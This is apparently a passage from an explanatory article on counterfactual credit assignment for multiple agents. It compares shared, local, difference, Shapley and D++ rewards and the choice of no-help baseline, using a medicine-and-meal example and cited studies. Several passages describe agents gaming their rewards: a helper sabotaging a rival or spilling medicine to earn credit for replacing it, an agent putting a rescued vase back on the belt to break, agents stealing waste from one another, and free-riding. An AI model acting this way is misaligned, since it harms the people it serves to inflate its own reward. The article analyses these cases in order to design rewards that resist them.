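# Rewarding helpers only for the benefit they caused: counterfactual credit among many agents

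## Why a rise in someone's welfare does not show who helped

Counterfactual credit assignment is a family of methods for rewarding the members of a group individually when the group produces a single result. Credit assignment means working out how much of a joint outcome to attribute to each agent or action. In the counterfactual version, the designer asks what would have happened if one agent had acted differently or been absent, and rewards that agent for the difference between that outcome and the actual one. Researchers developed these methods mostly for teams of learning programs and robots, but the arithmetic applies equally to people and organisations.

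The difficulty is greatest when the group's job is to benefit someone else. Suppose a patient sees two doctors, rests for a week and recovers. The first doctor may have cured her, or the second may have, or neither may have made any difference. Anyone who wants to pay the doctors for what they did has to find out which of these happened. A *helper* here is an agent whose reward depends on benefiting someone else, and the *recipient* is the person or agent whose welfare the helpers should raise.

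Most of the relevant work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) takes its definition from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been correct, so it has to try actions repeatedly and compare the rewards. Its *policy* is the rule, often partly random, by which it picks an action in each situation. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training changes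 the policy to raise the expected return. The agent will therefore learn to raise whatever number the designer uses as the reward, so a designer who wants the agent to help has to find a number that goes up when it does.

### Paying for another's welfare

The most direct way to reward a helper is to give it the same reward the recipient gets, but this requires knowing what the recipient wants. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a method intended to work without this knowledge. Its altruistic agent tries to widen the *choice* of another agent, the leader, on the argument that having more options makes most goals easier to reach. The paper measures choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of situations the leader could be in after a given number of steps. Entropic choice is the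 entropy of the probability distribution over those situations, so situations the leader rarely reaches add little. Immediate choice, which takes the least computation, is the entropy of the leader's next action. The altruistic agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time.

In one test on a small grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the altruistic agent stood on a switch that held a door open. The altruistic agent learned to stand on the switch when its look-ahead was long enough and its discount factor high enough, although its reward did not include the apple. In another test, the apple lay in a dead end, and an altruistic agent with a short look-ahead and a high discount factor blocked the way in because a leader in a dead end has few options.

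That failure concerns what counts as welfare. A game of tag, in which three altruistic agents protect a leader from pursuers, shows the problem of attribution. At every step, all three received the leader's current immediate choice as their reward, less a small penalty for any protector that crossed the boundaries of the playing area. The pursuers caught the leader less often than they did with no protectors, with random ones, or with protectors trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to their signal arriving at every step rather than only at a capture. But catches per episode measure only how well the team did. Three competent protectors could earn the same score as one very good protector with two idle companions, and in both cases all three would receive the same reward for the leader's immediate choice.

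The entropic measure of the leader's options conditions on the helper's own actions, so the helper cannot raise its score merely by moving unpredictably. But the measure does not show how many options the leader would have had without the helper.

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, defines kindness as the motivation to maximise the recipient's reward. Because a language model has no direct information about what its conversation partner finds rewarding, Hewson uses the model's own reward as a stand-in. The model writes a reply, predicts the other person's answer, then swaps the names on the messages and scores that answer as if it were its own. The paper reports no experiments, and Hewson acknowledges that the method assumes people share the model's preferences and ignores everyone outside the conversation. The score also cannot show who helped, because it measures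 the level of the person's reward rather than the change the model caused. A person whose day is already going well would tend to score high whatever the model wrote, and if two assistants were advising the same person, each would be credited with all of that person's reward.

Later proposals have mostly refined what goes into the welfare measure, often for a single assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to raise a programmer's *empowerment*, roughly how much the programmer's actions influence what happens later. The assistant learns to write the predictable code and stop where a real decision begins. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline assistant 78% of the time. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses the assistance game, a model in which one human and one assistant optimise a shared reward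 function. Both papers involve only one assistant, so neither has to separate one helper's contribution from another's.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) computes each person's power from their chances of achieving a wide range of possible goals, then combines the results across people in a way that favours the least powerful. This determines whose welfare counts and by how much, but the score depends on the state of the world. The paper considers one AI system, but if two systems pursued the same objective, both would get the same score for the same state, whichever of them had brought it about.

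Some researchers leave out the welfare reward. In the simulations of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents that regulate an internal state, such as hunger, learned to help a partner when the partner's state affected their own, but not when they only observed the partner's state. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in toy worlds where one agent can fetch food for another. An agent built this way should benefit from its partner's relief no matter who supplied the food, so coupling moves the attribution problem into the agent's own state but does not solve it.

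Measuring welfare over a longer period makes it harder to tell who helped. *Position* (2026) argues that providers of language models should offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, with rewards for outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards goals. There is a good case for this, since the answer a user enjoys today is often not the one that serves them best. But over months a user also gets advice from friends, changes jobs, and works at the goal unaided, and all of these affect the same measured outcome.

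Among these papers, the closest to attribution is a study of harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander shares the same space. They measure the bystander's loss by taking the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, and subtracting the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so the difference is due to the assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. A designer could use the same kind of subtraction to reward help, but Yang and colleagues use it only as a measurement. They train their assistant on the user's empowerment with nothing subtracted.

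### Medicine and a meal

Suppose a person needs medicine, worth 10 points of welfare, and a meal, worth 4. Two helpers, A and B, can each bring one of these at a cost of 1. The designer wants a high *total value*, the recipient's welfare minus the helpers' costs. Total value is highest when one helper brings the medicine and the other brings the meal, which gives 14 − 2 = 12. Each helper bears its own cost, which is separate from any reward the designer pays.

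One simple scheme is a *shared reward*, which gives every helper the same amount, based on the joint outcome. Here that amount is the recipient's welfare. Another is a *local reward*, which a helper gets for an act that looks helpful, regardless of how much difference it made. Here it is 10 for delivering medicine and 4 for delivering a meal.

| What happened | Recipient's welfare | Total value | Shared reward (A, B) | Local reward (A, B) |
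|---|---|---|---|---|
| B brings the medicine, A is idle | 10 | 9 | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| A and B both bring the medicine | 10 | 8 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A neighbour brings the medicine, A and B are idle | 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B brings the medicine, A brings the meal | 14 | 12 | 14, 14 | 4, 10 |

The recipient's welfare rises by 10 in each of the first three rows, so the shared reward is the same in all three. In the first row, idle A earns 10 for B's delivery and ends up ahead of B, who also earns 10 but loses 1 by doing the work. A would still do better by bringing the meal than by staying idle, since 14 − 1 is more than 10, but the scheme makes A prefer that B carry the medicine. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this temptation for teams of workers in 1982.

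A learner also has to discover the value of the meal from rewards that B's behaviour affects. Chaput and colleagues describe how, in a larger team, the one agent that behaves badly keeps receiving praise and has little reason to change, while the others, whose rewards it lowers, start changing behaviour that was fine. A bad agent can also make the team do worse, rather than simply contribute nothing. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) paired language models on mathematics problems and found some pairs in which the model that gave the final answer did better alone. A shared reward would still credit that model's partner for every right answer.

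The local reward stops A from being idle, but it can lead both helpers to bring the same thing. If both bring the medicine, they earn 20 between them for a benefit of 10, and the recipient goes without a meal. Neither has a reason to switch, because a helper gets 10 − 1 = 9 for bringing the medicine, even as a duplicate, and only 4 − 1 = 3 for bringing the meal. Chaput and colleagues give the example of agents that are rewarded for each piece of waste they take to the bin and may learn to steal it from one another. In another of their examples, two agents meet at a narrow bridge and neither will let the other cross first.

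Making the helpers care about the recipient does not solve this problem. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines an altruistic agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average of everyone else's, where λ is negative for spite, 0 for pure self-interest and positive for concern. With λ = 1 and the recipient counted as one of three agents, the first row of the table gives idle A a reward of 0 + (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, while B, who did the work, gets −1 + (10 + 0)/2 = 4. The formula is a reasonable description of caring about somebody, and the paper uses it to infer how much agents care from how they behave, but it does not record who did what.

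### Three uses of credit

Researchers have proposed many remedies, but their work is harder to follow because "credit" has three different meanings in this literature. *Assembling the CREW* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents that write the related-work section of a scientific paper, mixes all three in one sentence. The stated aim is to "fairly distribute this shared reward", the inspiration is a training method called COMA, and the formula is a difference reward, which compares the actual outcome with the outcome without one agent's contribution.

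One purpose of a reward is to guide what each helper does. If B is already on the way with the medicine, A's reward must be higher for bringing the meal than for bringing a second dose. For this purpose, the rewards to A and B don't need to add up to any particular total.

The purpose of fair division is to split a benefit that already exists, so the shares must add up to the total. When A and B have both brought the same medicine, their positions are identical, and an even split gives them 5 each. That may well be just, but it still gives 5 for a delivery that added nothing.

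Credit can also mean a quantity that a training algorithm uses to reduce noise. Suppose A brings the meal on half of all days and B brings the medicine on half, independently of each other. Leaving out costs, the shared reward gives A 4 on a day when only A works and 10 on a day when only B works. Comparing those two days makes idleness look better. Over many days, A's reward averages 9 when it works and 5 when it does not, which correctly favors working, but A needs many days to find that out.

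*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method for teams of this kind that shortens the wait. COMA subtracts a baseline from the outcome. The baseline is the average outcome over A's possible actions, weighted by how often A's policy picks each, with B's action held fixed. On a day when B delivers, that average is 12, so working scores 14 − 12 = 2 and idling scores 10 − 12 = −2. On a day when B does nothing, the average is 2 and the scores are again 2 and −2, so B's behaviour no longer affects A's signal.

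The subtraction does not change what A is learning to maximise. The algorithm pushes the policy towards each action in proportion to the score that followed it. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, b for the baseline, and ∇ for the direction in which the policy's adjustable settings would raise a quantity. The average push that b contributes is

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0,

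because b does not depend on which action A took and probabilities always sum to 1. The agents still climb towards a higher shared reward, only less erratically. So the 2 in the example is no payment for anything. If A brought the meal every single day, its baseline on a day when B delivers would be 14 and its score would be 0, for a meal worth 4.

The study by Li and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse steering with noise reduction. A Thinker model writes out reasoning and a Solver model gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets alone. Li and colleagues say that this discourages free-riding, which means collecting reward from others' work while avoiding the effort of one's own. They also prove that the subtraction leaves the expected update the same as under the shared reward, provided the solo score does not depend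 on what the Thinker wrote. The two claims are compatible only if "discourages" is meant weakly. On a problem where the Thinker made no difference, the shared reward for a right answer would reinforce whatever it wrote. The subtraction removes that reinforcement, but its effects would have averaged out over many attempts anyway.

The proof covers an idealised version of the method, which in practice reshapes and normalises the credit before using it. The measured gains are uneven. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the MATH500 test was 77.6% with this credit and 75.4% with a shared reward, but on AMC23, a set of competition problems, it was 45% with this credit and 57.5% with the shared reward.

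*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains agents using the Shapley value, a formula from fair division. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of a shared reward for the team's accuracy, a reward for how well the agent used its tools, and a credit based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. Its usual defence is that it divides a benefit fairly, but fairness alone does not guarantee that an agent's reward is larger for the better action, as training requires.

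## Difference rewards: paying for what would have been lost

A helper's reward is certain to be larger for the better action if it equals the total value minus a quantity the helper cannot change. The *difference reward* has this form. It is the total value that occurred minus the total value in a comparison case without the helper's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here i is one helper, and z lists everyone's actions, including i's. G(z) is the total value that followed. The list z₋ᵢ leaves out i's action, and cᵢ is a fixed stand-in for that action, such as doing nothing. The second term is the *no-help baseline*.

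Suppose A brings the medicine, worth 10, at a cost of 1, while B is idle. Then G(z) = 9. Without A's trip there would be no medicine and no cost, so the baseline is 0 and D_A = 9. This is the 10 points of welfare that A added, which is A's *credit*, minus the 1 point that A spent. A person who makes the trip already bears its cost, so paying them D_A would charge them for it twice. The designer should pay only the credit.

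The formula comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) wanted to control large groups of learning programs, such as those that run a constellation of satellites or the routers of a communication network, where no central controller can direct each program separately. The designer has a "world utility", a number that rates the behaviour of the whole system, and must choose a reward for each program that will make this number high. They proposed the "wonderful life utility", named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) gave a more general version, in which the designer may subtract from the world utility any term that does not depend on the agent's own move.

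Wolpert and Tumer were designing for software, which they point out gives the designer unusual freedom. A regulator has to work around what companies already want, but a program's goals come only from its reward function, so its designer can use Dᵢ itself as the reward, cost included.

### Why the helper gains only when the total does

Hold the other helpers' actions fixed and let helper i choose between two actions, a and a′. Write K for the baseline G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ). If K is the same number whichever action i takes, then

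Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = [G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − K] − [G(a, z₋ᵢ) − K] = G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ).

K cancels when comparing two of a helper's actions, so any switch that raises the helper's difference reward raises total value by the same amount. If B brings the medicine and A stays idle, D_A is 0 and total value is 9. If A brings the meal instead, D_A is 4 − 1 = 3 and total value is 12. If A brings a second dose of medicine, D_A is −1 and total value is 8, whereas a local reward would have given A 10 for that dose.

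Local rewards cause the same problem in network routing. A conventional router sends each packet along the path it estimates to be quickest, even if this causes bottlenecks elsewhere. Wolpert and Tumer report simulations in which learning routers, each with an approximate difference reward, achieved significantly better overall throughput than routers that were always given the true shortest paths.

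Wolpert and Tumer call an agent's reward *factored* if, with everyone else's actions held fixed, it rises exactly when the world utility rises. The two need not rise by the same amount. They prove that a reward is factored if and only if it is an increasing function of the world utility, where the function may vary with the past and with the other agents' actions. The shared reward is factored because it is the world utility itself.

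The shared reward and the difference reward therefore rank A's options identically while B's action stays fixed. When B brings the medicine, A gains 4 by bringing the meal under either reward, since the shared reward rises from 10 to 14 and the difference reward from 0 to 4. Li and colleagues' proof for language models requires the same condition on the subtracted term. The difference reward does change what A gets for doing nothing and how clearly A can see the gain of 4.

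A milder requirement is that total value should rise whenever every helper's reward rises. Any scheme in which the rewards add up to the total value meets this requirement, but Wolpert and Tumer use the example of rush-hour traffic to show that it guarantees very little. If each driver's reward is a quick journey and the total is the sum of these rewards, then a change that speeds up every driver must raise the total. But each driver chooses only for himself, and the result is a jam. The proof above works because it concerns the choice that a single helper faces.

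The condition on K is easy to violate by accident. Suppose B watches A and then brings whatever A did not. If A brings the medicine, B brings the meal. Deleting only A's delivery from the record leaves welfare of 4, so A's credit is 14 − 4 = 10. If A brings the meal, B brings the medicine, and A's credit is 14 − 10 = 4. The recipient is equally well off either way, yet A earns 6 more for carrying the medicine. Even if the medicine trip lowered total value by 5 compared with the meal trip, A would still prefer it. This happens because A's choice changes what B does, and B's action is part of the baseline. To fix this, Wolpert and Tumer remove everything that A's action influenced, which they call its *effect set*, along with the action itself, and they prove that the resulting reward is factored.

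### One helper among a hundred

In this example, a recipient has 100 separate needs, each worth 4, and each of 100 helpers is responsible for a different one. Each helper meets its need on half of all days, independently of the others. We ignore costs and ask what helper A can learn from its rewards.

Under the shared reward, A's work adds 4 to a total that also includes the work of 99 others. Their combined contribution averages 198 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 20, five times the effect A is trying to detect. If A compared its average reward on working days with its average on idle days, it would need about 200 days of each before the 4-point gap was twice its standard error. Under the difference reward, the others' contribution appears in both terms and cancels, so A gets 4 when it works and 0 when it does not, and one day of each is enough to detect the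 effect.

Difference rewards would also cost less if paid in cash. Average welfare is 200 a day, so a designer who paid the shared reward would hand out 20,000 a day. Difference rewards would total 200 a day.

In real cases, one helper's contribution often depends on what the others do, so some noise remains after the subtraction. Wolpert and Tumer measure it with a ratio they call *learnability*, which is how strongly a reward responds to changes in the agent's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to changes in everyone else's. Their example is a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose reward is US GDP. Almost everything that moves GDP has nothing to do with him. If his reward is instead GDP minus what GDP would have been without him, most of those other influences cancel out. Their later paper compares the shared reward to stock options, which give an employee a reason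 to want the company to do well. Options work better in small companies, because an employee of a large one can hardly tell how his actions affect the share price.

A designer generally cannot make a reward both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned. A reward with no noise from other agents would have to depend on A's action alone, as the local reward does. But the value of A's medicine depends on whether B has brought some too, so a reward that ignores B must sometimes be wrong.

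Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested these ideas in the early 2000s on a problem from the physics of very small devices. Given 100 measuring instruments, each with its own fixed error, the designer wants a subset whose average error is as close to zero as possible. One learning agent per instrument decided whether that instrument joined the subset. Each agent was deliberately simple. It kept running averages of its rewards for joining and for staying out, weighted toward recent rewards, and tended to pick the option with the better average. Runs lasted 200 steps, the first 20 of them random, and the results were averaged over 1,000 runs, 50 for each of 20 sets of instruments.

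Agents with the shared reward had difficulty learning and did worse than a greedy search, which proposed new subsets and kept any that improved on the best so far. Agents did best with a difference reward whose baseline averages over the agent's own possible actions. With 1,000 instruments, they outperformed the greedy search by up to a factor of twenty. The choice of baseline mattered a good deal. With a single fixed action as the baseline, results improved only about as fast as those of random choice as the number of instruments grew.

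In an earlier simulation, described in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) had 168 agents choose which night to visit a bar that was best when neither empty nor crowded. With the shared reward, the group took 1,250 weeks to reach the best outcome in one version and 6,500 in another. With the difference reward, it was five times as fast in the first version and more than thirty times as fast in the second.

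These are small simulations by the method's inventors, who had an exact formula for total value in each one. They could compute what would have happened without an agent by changing one entry. Nobody has such a formula for a patient's recovery, so the results show how much the subtraction helps once the baseline is known, but not how to find the baseline.

### Redundant and jointly necessary help

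The difference reward gives its oddest results when the helpers' contributions overlap. Suppose the medicine in the running example sometimes comes in a crate that two helpers must lift together.

| What happened | Recipient's gain | A's credit | B's credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brings the medicine, B is idle | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B each bring the medicine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
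| A and B lift the crate, which neither could lift alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The middle row shows *redundant help*, where any one of the helpers would have been enough. Without A's delivery, the recipient would still have B's, so A's credit is 10 − 10 = 0. B's credit is 0 for the same reason. The recipient is 10 points better off, but A and B have each spent 1 point and receive nothing.

Zero is the right reward for guiding A's choice, because A's trip adds nothing when B is coming anyway. Any positive payment for the duplicate trip would weaken A's reason to avoid it. But A and B can't tell from their zero rewards which of them should switch. If both bring a meal tomorrow instead, the recipient will have two meals and no medicine.

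The difference reward also doesn't discourage all duplication. Suppose the recipient has already eaten, and each delivery of medicine independently has an 80% chance of arriving. A's delivery matters only when it arrives and B's does not, which happens 16% of the time. A's credit is 10 then and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the expected benefit of adding A's trip to B's. Here that average is 1.6, which is more than the trip costs, so the second trip is worthwhile and the reward supports it. With a 90% chance of arrival, the average falls to 0.9 and the second trip is no longer worth making.

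It can still look unjust. At 80% reliability, the backup helper gets no credit on roughly five days out of six, including many on which it delivered a good dose. A deeper complaint is that A's credit depends on B's conduct. Suppose A brings the medicine at noon and B arrives at one o'clock with another dose that B would have brought anyway. If an hour's delay would have done the recipient no harm, A's credit drops from 10 to 0, even though A did everything right. A spiteful B could deprive A of 10 at a cost of 1. The alignment proof does not rule this out. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that when one agent raises its own factored reward, the effects on other agents' rewards can be arbitrarily bad, so long as the world utility does not fall. A designer who owes the helpers a fair share of what they achieved needs another rule, such as the Shapley value.

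In the last row the help is *jointly necessary*, because the recipient gets nothing if either helper is missing. Each helper therefore has a credit of 10, and the designer pays 20 for a benefit of 10. Again, this is the right signal to each helper separately. If B is lifting, A's decision to lift is worth 10 to the recipient, so A should compare its own cost with the full 10.

But the two decisions taken together can be wrong. Suppose each helper loses 6 by lifting instead of 1. If both lift, total value is 10 − 12 = −2, so it would be better for both to stay at home. But if B is lifting anyway, A's staying at home would lower total value to −6, because B's effort would be wasted. A receives a credit of 10 and loses 6, so A is better off lifting, and the same is true of B. Wolpert (2003) describes the general limit in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*. In a factored system, no agent wants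 to change its action exactly when no single agent's change could raise the world utility, but a simultaneous change by several agents might still raise it.

### Imagined partners

With a lifting cost of 1 again, lifting together is worthwhile, with a total value of 8. But two idle helpers will not start lifting together by following their difference rewards. If A tries to lift the crate alone, it does not move, so A gets a credit of 0 and loses 1. The shared reward is no better, because the recipient's welfare is 0 whether or not A tries.

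If A tries things at random, it will sometimes find B at the crate at the same time. If B is there on 5% of days, A's attempts earn an average credit of 0.5, less than the 1 subtracted for each attempt, so A learns to stop trying. B is then even less likely to find a partner. The odds worsen quickly as the task needs more helpers. If six must act together and each of the other five is in place 10% of the time, A's attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries. The difference reward is accurate for every failure, but it doesn't show how close A came to succeeding.

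Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward for these near misses. Where the difference reward compares the world with the helper to the world without it, D++ compares the actual world with one that contains extra copies of the helper, all doing what it is doing:

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n added copies of i) − G(z)] / n

Suppose lifting the crate takes three helpers, and only the recipient's welfare counts. A is at the crate alone. Adding one copy of A makes two lifters, which is too few, so D++(A, 1) = 0. Adding two copies makes three, which is enough to lift the crate, so D++(A, 2) = 10/2 = 5. A therefore receives 5 for being in the right place, whereas the ordinary difference reward gives it nothing. If A were idle, D++ would give it nothing, because its copies would be idle too.

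Once enough real partners are present, extra copies add no value and D++ falls to zero, so a designer needs both rewards and a rule for choosing between them. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) sets out the procedure. The designer first computes the ordinary difference reward, then computes D++ with enough copies to make up a full team around the helper. If D++ is no larger, the helper receives the difference reward. Otherwise, the designer adds copies one at a time and gives the helper the first D++ value that is higher than the one before. In the example, A receives 5 when it is alone. When B joins, a single copy completes the team and A receives 10/1 = 10. When the third helper arrives, the crate actually moves, D++ is 0, and A receives its ordinary difference reward of 10.

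Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on simulated robots that explore a landscape with valuable sites. One set-up had 12 robots and 10 sites, and a site counted only if three robots observed it together. Another required six robots to observe a site together. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by keeping those with the best rewards and mutating them. Teams trained with D++ outperformed those trained with the shared reward or the ordinary difference reward. The teams without D++ had particular trouble when a site needed more robots or robots of different kinds.

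Imagined copies of an agent are the wrong partners if the job needs different skills. If one helper has to lift the crate and another has to unlock it, adding more lifters won't help. Dixit and colleagues therefore let each agent imagine partners of other types and learn from experience which types tend to complete a team. They tested this with ten simulated rovers and 18 sites that each needed three observers of suitable types. Rovers that imagined only copies of themselves failed to coordinate. Learning which partners to imagine gave results more than 40% better than picking the types at random. But Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that reward shaping still relies on agents finding a suitable joint action by chance, and they propose adding counterfactual suggestions about what to try.

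D++ gives up the property that made the difference reward attractive, that an agent can raise its own reward only by raising total value. When A strains at the crate alone, total value falls by 1 and A's reward goes up. Suppose there are two identical crates, each needing two lifters, with A at one and B at the other. A earns 10 because an imagined copy of A would get A's crate moving. B earns 10 in the same way, and the recipient gets nothing. A would still earn 10 if it joined B, so it has no reason to move. During training in a simulator, this wastes only computing time, and the designer can go back to the ordinary difference reward once the agents have learned to work together. A designer who paid real helpers by D++ could keep paying 20 a day without either crate being lifted.

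## Choosing the no-help baseline

The alignment proof holds for any baseline that the helper's choice cannot affect, so the designer has many options. The baseline could be a world in which the helper never existed, a world in which it stood still for five minutes, or the number zero, which turns the difference reward back into the shared reward. The choice of baseline changes what helpers earn and how fast they learn. It also matters because the helper can influence some baselines that look fixed. To specify a baseline fully, the designer has to decide how long the helper is missing, what it does instead of helping, whether the other helpers react, and how the recipient would have managed alone.

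One option is to use the recipient's condition when the helper arrived as the baseline, which requires no estimate of what would have happened without help. If her welfare was 0 then and is 10 now, A's credit is 10. But this credits A for B's deliveries and for recoveries that would have happened anyway. It also gives no credit to a helper who keeps a patient stable for a month when the patient would otherwise have got worse.

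Research on side effects shows another problem with this shortcut. To keep an agent from needlessly damaging its surroundings, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from its task reward that grew with the distance between the current state and a baseline state. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, the agent left the dish alone, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

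### Absent from the start, or idle for one step

A *whole-episode baseline* removes the helper for the entire period being judged, which reinforcement learning calls an episode. A *one-step baseline* keeps the helper's earlier actions and removes only its latest one. The one-step baseline is much easier to calculate because the imagined world matches the real one until that action. It also shows which of the helper's actions made the difference.

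But a helper can exploit it. Suppose the recipient needs her medicine in the evening. B makes the trip to bring it in the morning, but A locks B out and brings its own dose in the evening. Or suppose the medicine is already on her shelf, and A spills it in the morning and replaces it in the evening. In both cases, she would have had her medicine if A had never been there.

| What A does | Credit for the morning act | Credit for the evening delivery | Step-by-step total | Whole-episode credit |
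|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks B out, then delivers | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spills the medicine, then replaces it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The morning act earns 0 because she does not need the medicine yet, and the designer compares her welfare only at that moment. By evening she has none, so without A's delivery her welfare would be 0, and A's credit is 10. The alignment proof still holds for the evening decision alone, because nothing A does in the evening can change the baseline of 0. But the baseline would have been 10 without A's morning act. A one-step baseline therefore rewards the right choice in each situation but also rewards A for creating bad situations.

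A learning program can develop this behavior without planning it, because if it locks B out once by accident and then collects 10, training will make it more likely to do so again. The problem can also arise without sabotage. Suppose A promises to bring the medicine every evening, and the recipient stops keeping a supply at home. A then gets a credit of 10 each evening, because the recipient would have nothing if A failed to come. But if A had never made the promise, the recipient would have kept her own supply.

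The whole-episode baseline gives the right answer in all these cases because it also removes the lock, the spill and the promise. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) designs payoffs of this kind for agents whose goal is a rating of the group's behaviour over time. But the designer has to estimate a world that has been diverging from the real one since the start of the episode. Suppose A helps for 30 days, and the designer's estimate of the recipient's welfare without A is off by 5 points on a typical day. If the errors are independent, the monthly total is off by about 5 × √30, or 27 points, which is nearly the value of seven meals. If the errors all go in the same direction because the designer misjudged how the recipient would have lived without A, the total is off by 150 points. A single monthly figure also makes it hard for A to tell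 which visits were worth making.

Krakovna and colleagues propose an intermediate baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which removes only the agent's latest action. They then run both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing from that point on, and compare the results. They introduced these forward runs, called *inaction rollouts*, because some harm is delayed. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, comparing the worlds immediately would show an intact vase in both, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too.

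The same idea closes the loophole for helpers. Write V_t for the total value if A acts as it really did up to step t and does nothing afterwards, and leave out A's own costs. If A's credit for step t is V_t − V_{t−1}, then over T steps the credits add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀.

V₀ is the value if A does nothing from the start, so the per-step credits add up to A's credit for the whole episode. When A spills the medicine and then replaces it, V₀ is 10, V₁ is 0 and V₂ is 10. The spill earns −10 and the replacement earns 10, so A's total is 0. The designer also learns which act did the damage. But each step now requires a forecast to the end of the episode, so the estimation problem remains.

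Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline to one in which the agent is inactive throughout, but their reason does not carry over to rewards for helping. In another of their tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. With inaction throughout as the baseline, the vase breaks in the comparison world, so the rescued vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase safe under every version they tried. The whole-episode baseline failed because the penalty applied even to welcome changes. A difference reward counts a welcome change as a gain, so undoing it lowers A's credit. The problem returns only if the designer gives the reward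 on delivery and never takes it back, because A can then collect 10 and carry the medicine away.

All these versions depend on what it means to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so the penalty ignores any coffee the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same mistake can give a helper far too much credit. If A drives the recipient to the clinic and the baseline has A letting go of the wheel at the first bend, A gets credit for saving the recipient's life. The comparison ought to begin before A takes the wheel, when the recipient might have taken a bus instead. Krakovna and colleagues mention a definition like this by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which inaction means that nobody ever switched the AI system on.

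### Doing nothing, or doing the usual thing

Wolpert and Tumer found that staying idle, the natural stand-in for a helper's action, is often not the best one for learning. They compared several stand-ins in a version of the bar problem, reported in their 2001 paper on payoff functions and a companion paper (Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*). Each week, 60 agents chose one of seven nights each to visit a bar. A night with x agents added x·e^(−x/3) to the week's total, and this contribution is largest when x is 3.

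With 60 agents and room for only 21, the total is highest, at about 6.6, when six nights have three visitors each and the other 42 agents crowd into the seventh. If the agents spread out evenly, every night is too full and the total is only about 3.4.

The agents reach the lopsided outcome only if some of them choose the crowded night, and a difference reward can give them a reason to. If the reward compares attending with staying at home, an agent on the crowded night earns almost exactly 0, because one more agent among 42 makes almost no difference. If it moved to a night with three visitors, it would make that night slightly worse and earn about −0.05. So it stays on the crowded night, even though nobody there enjoys it.

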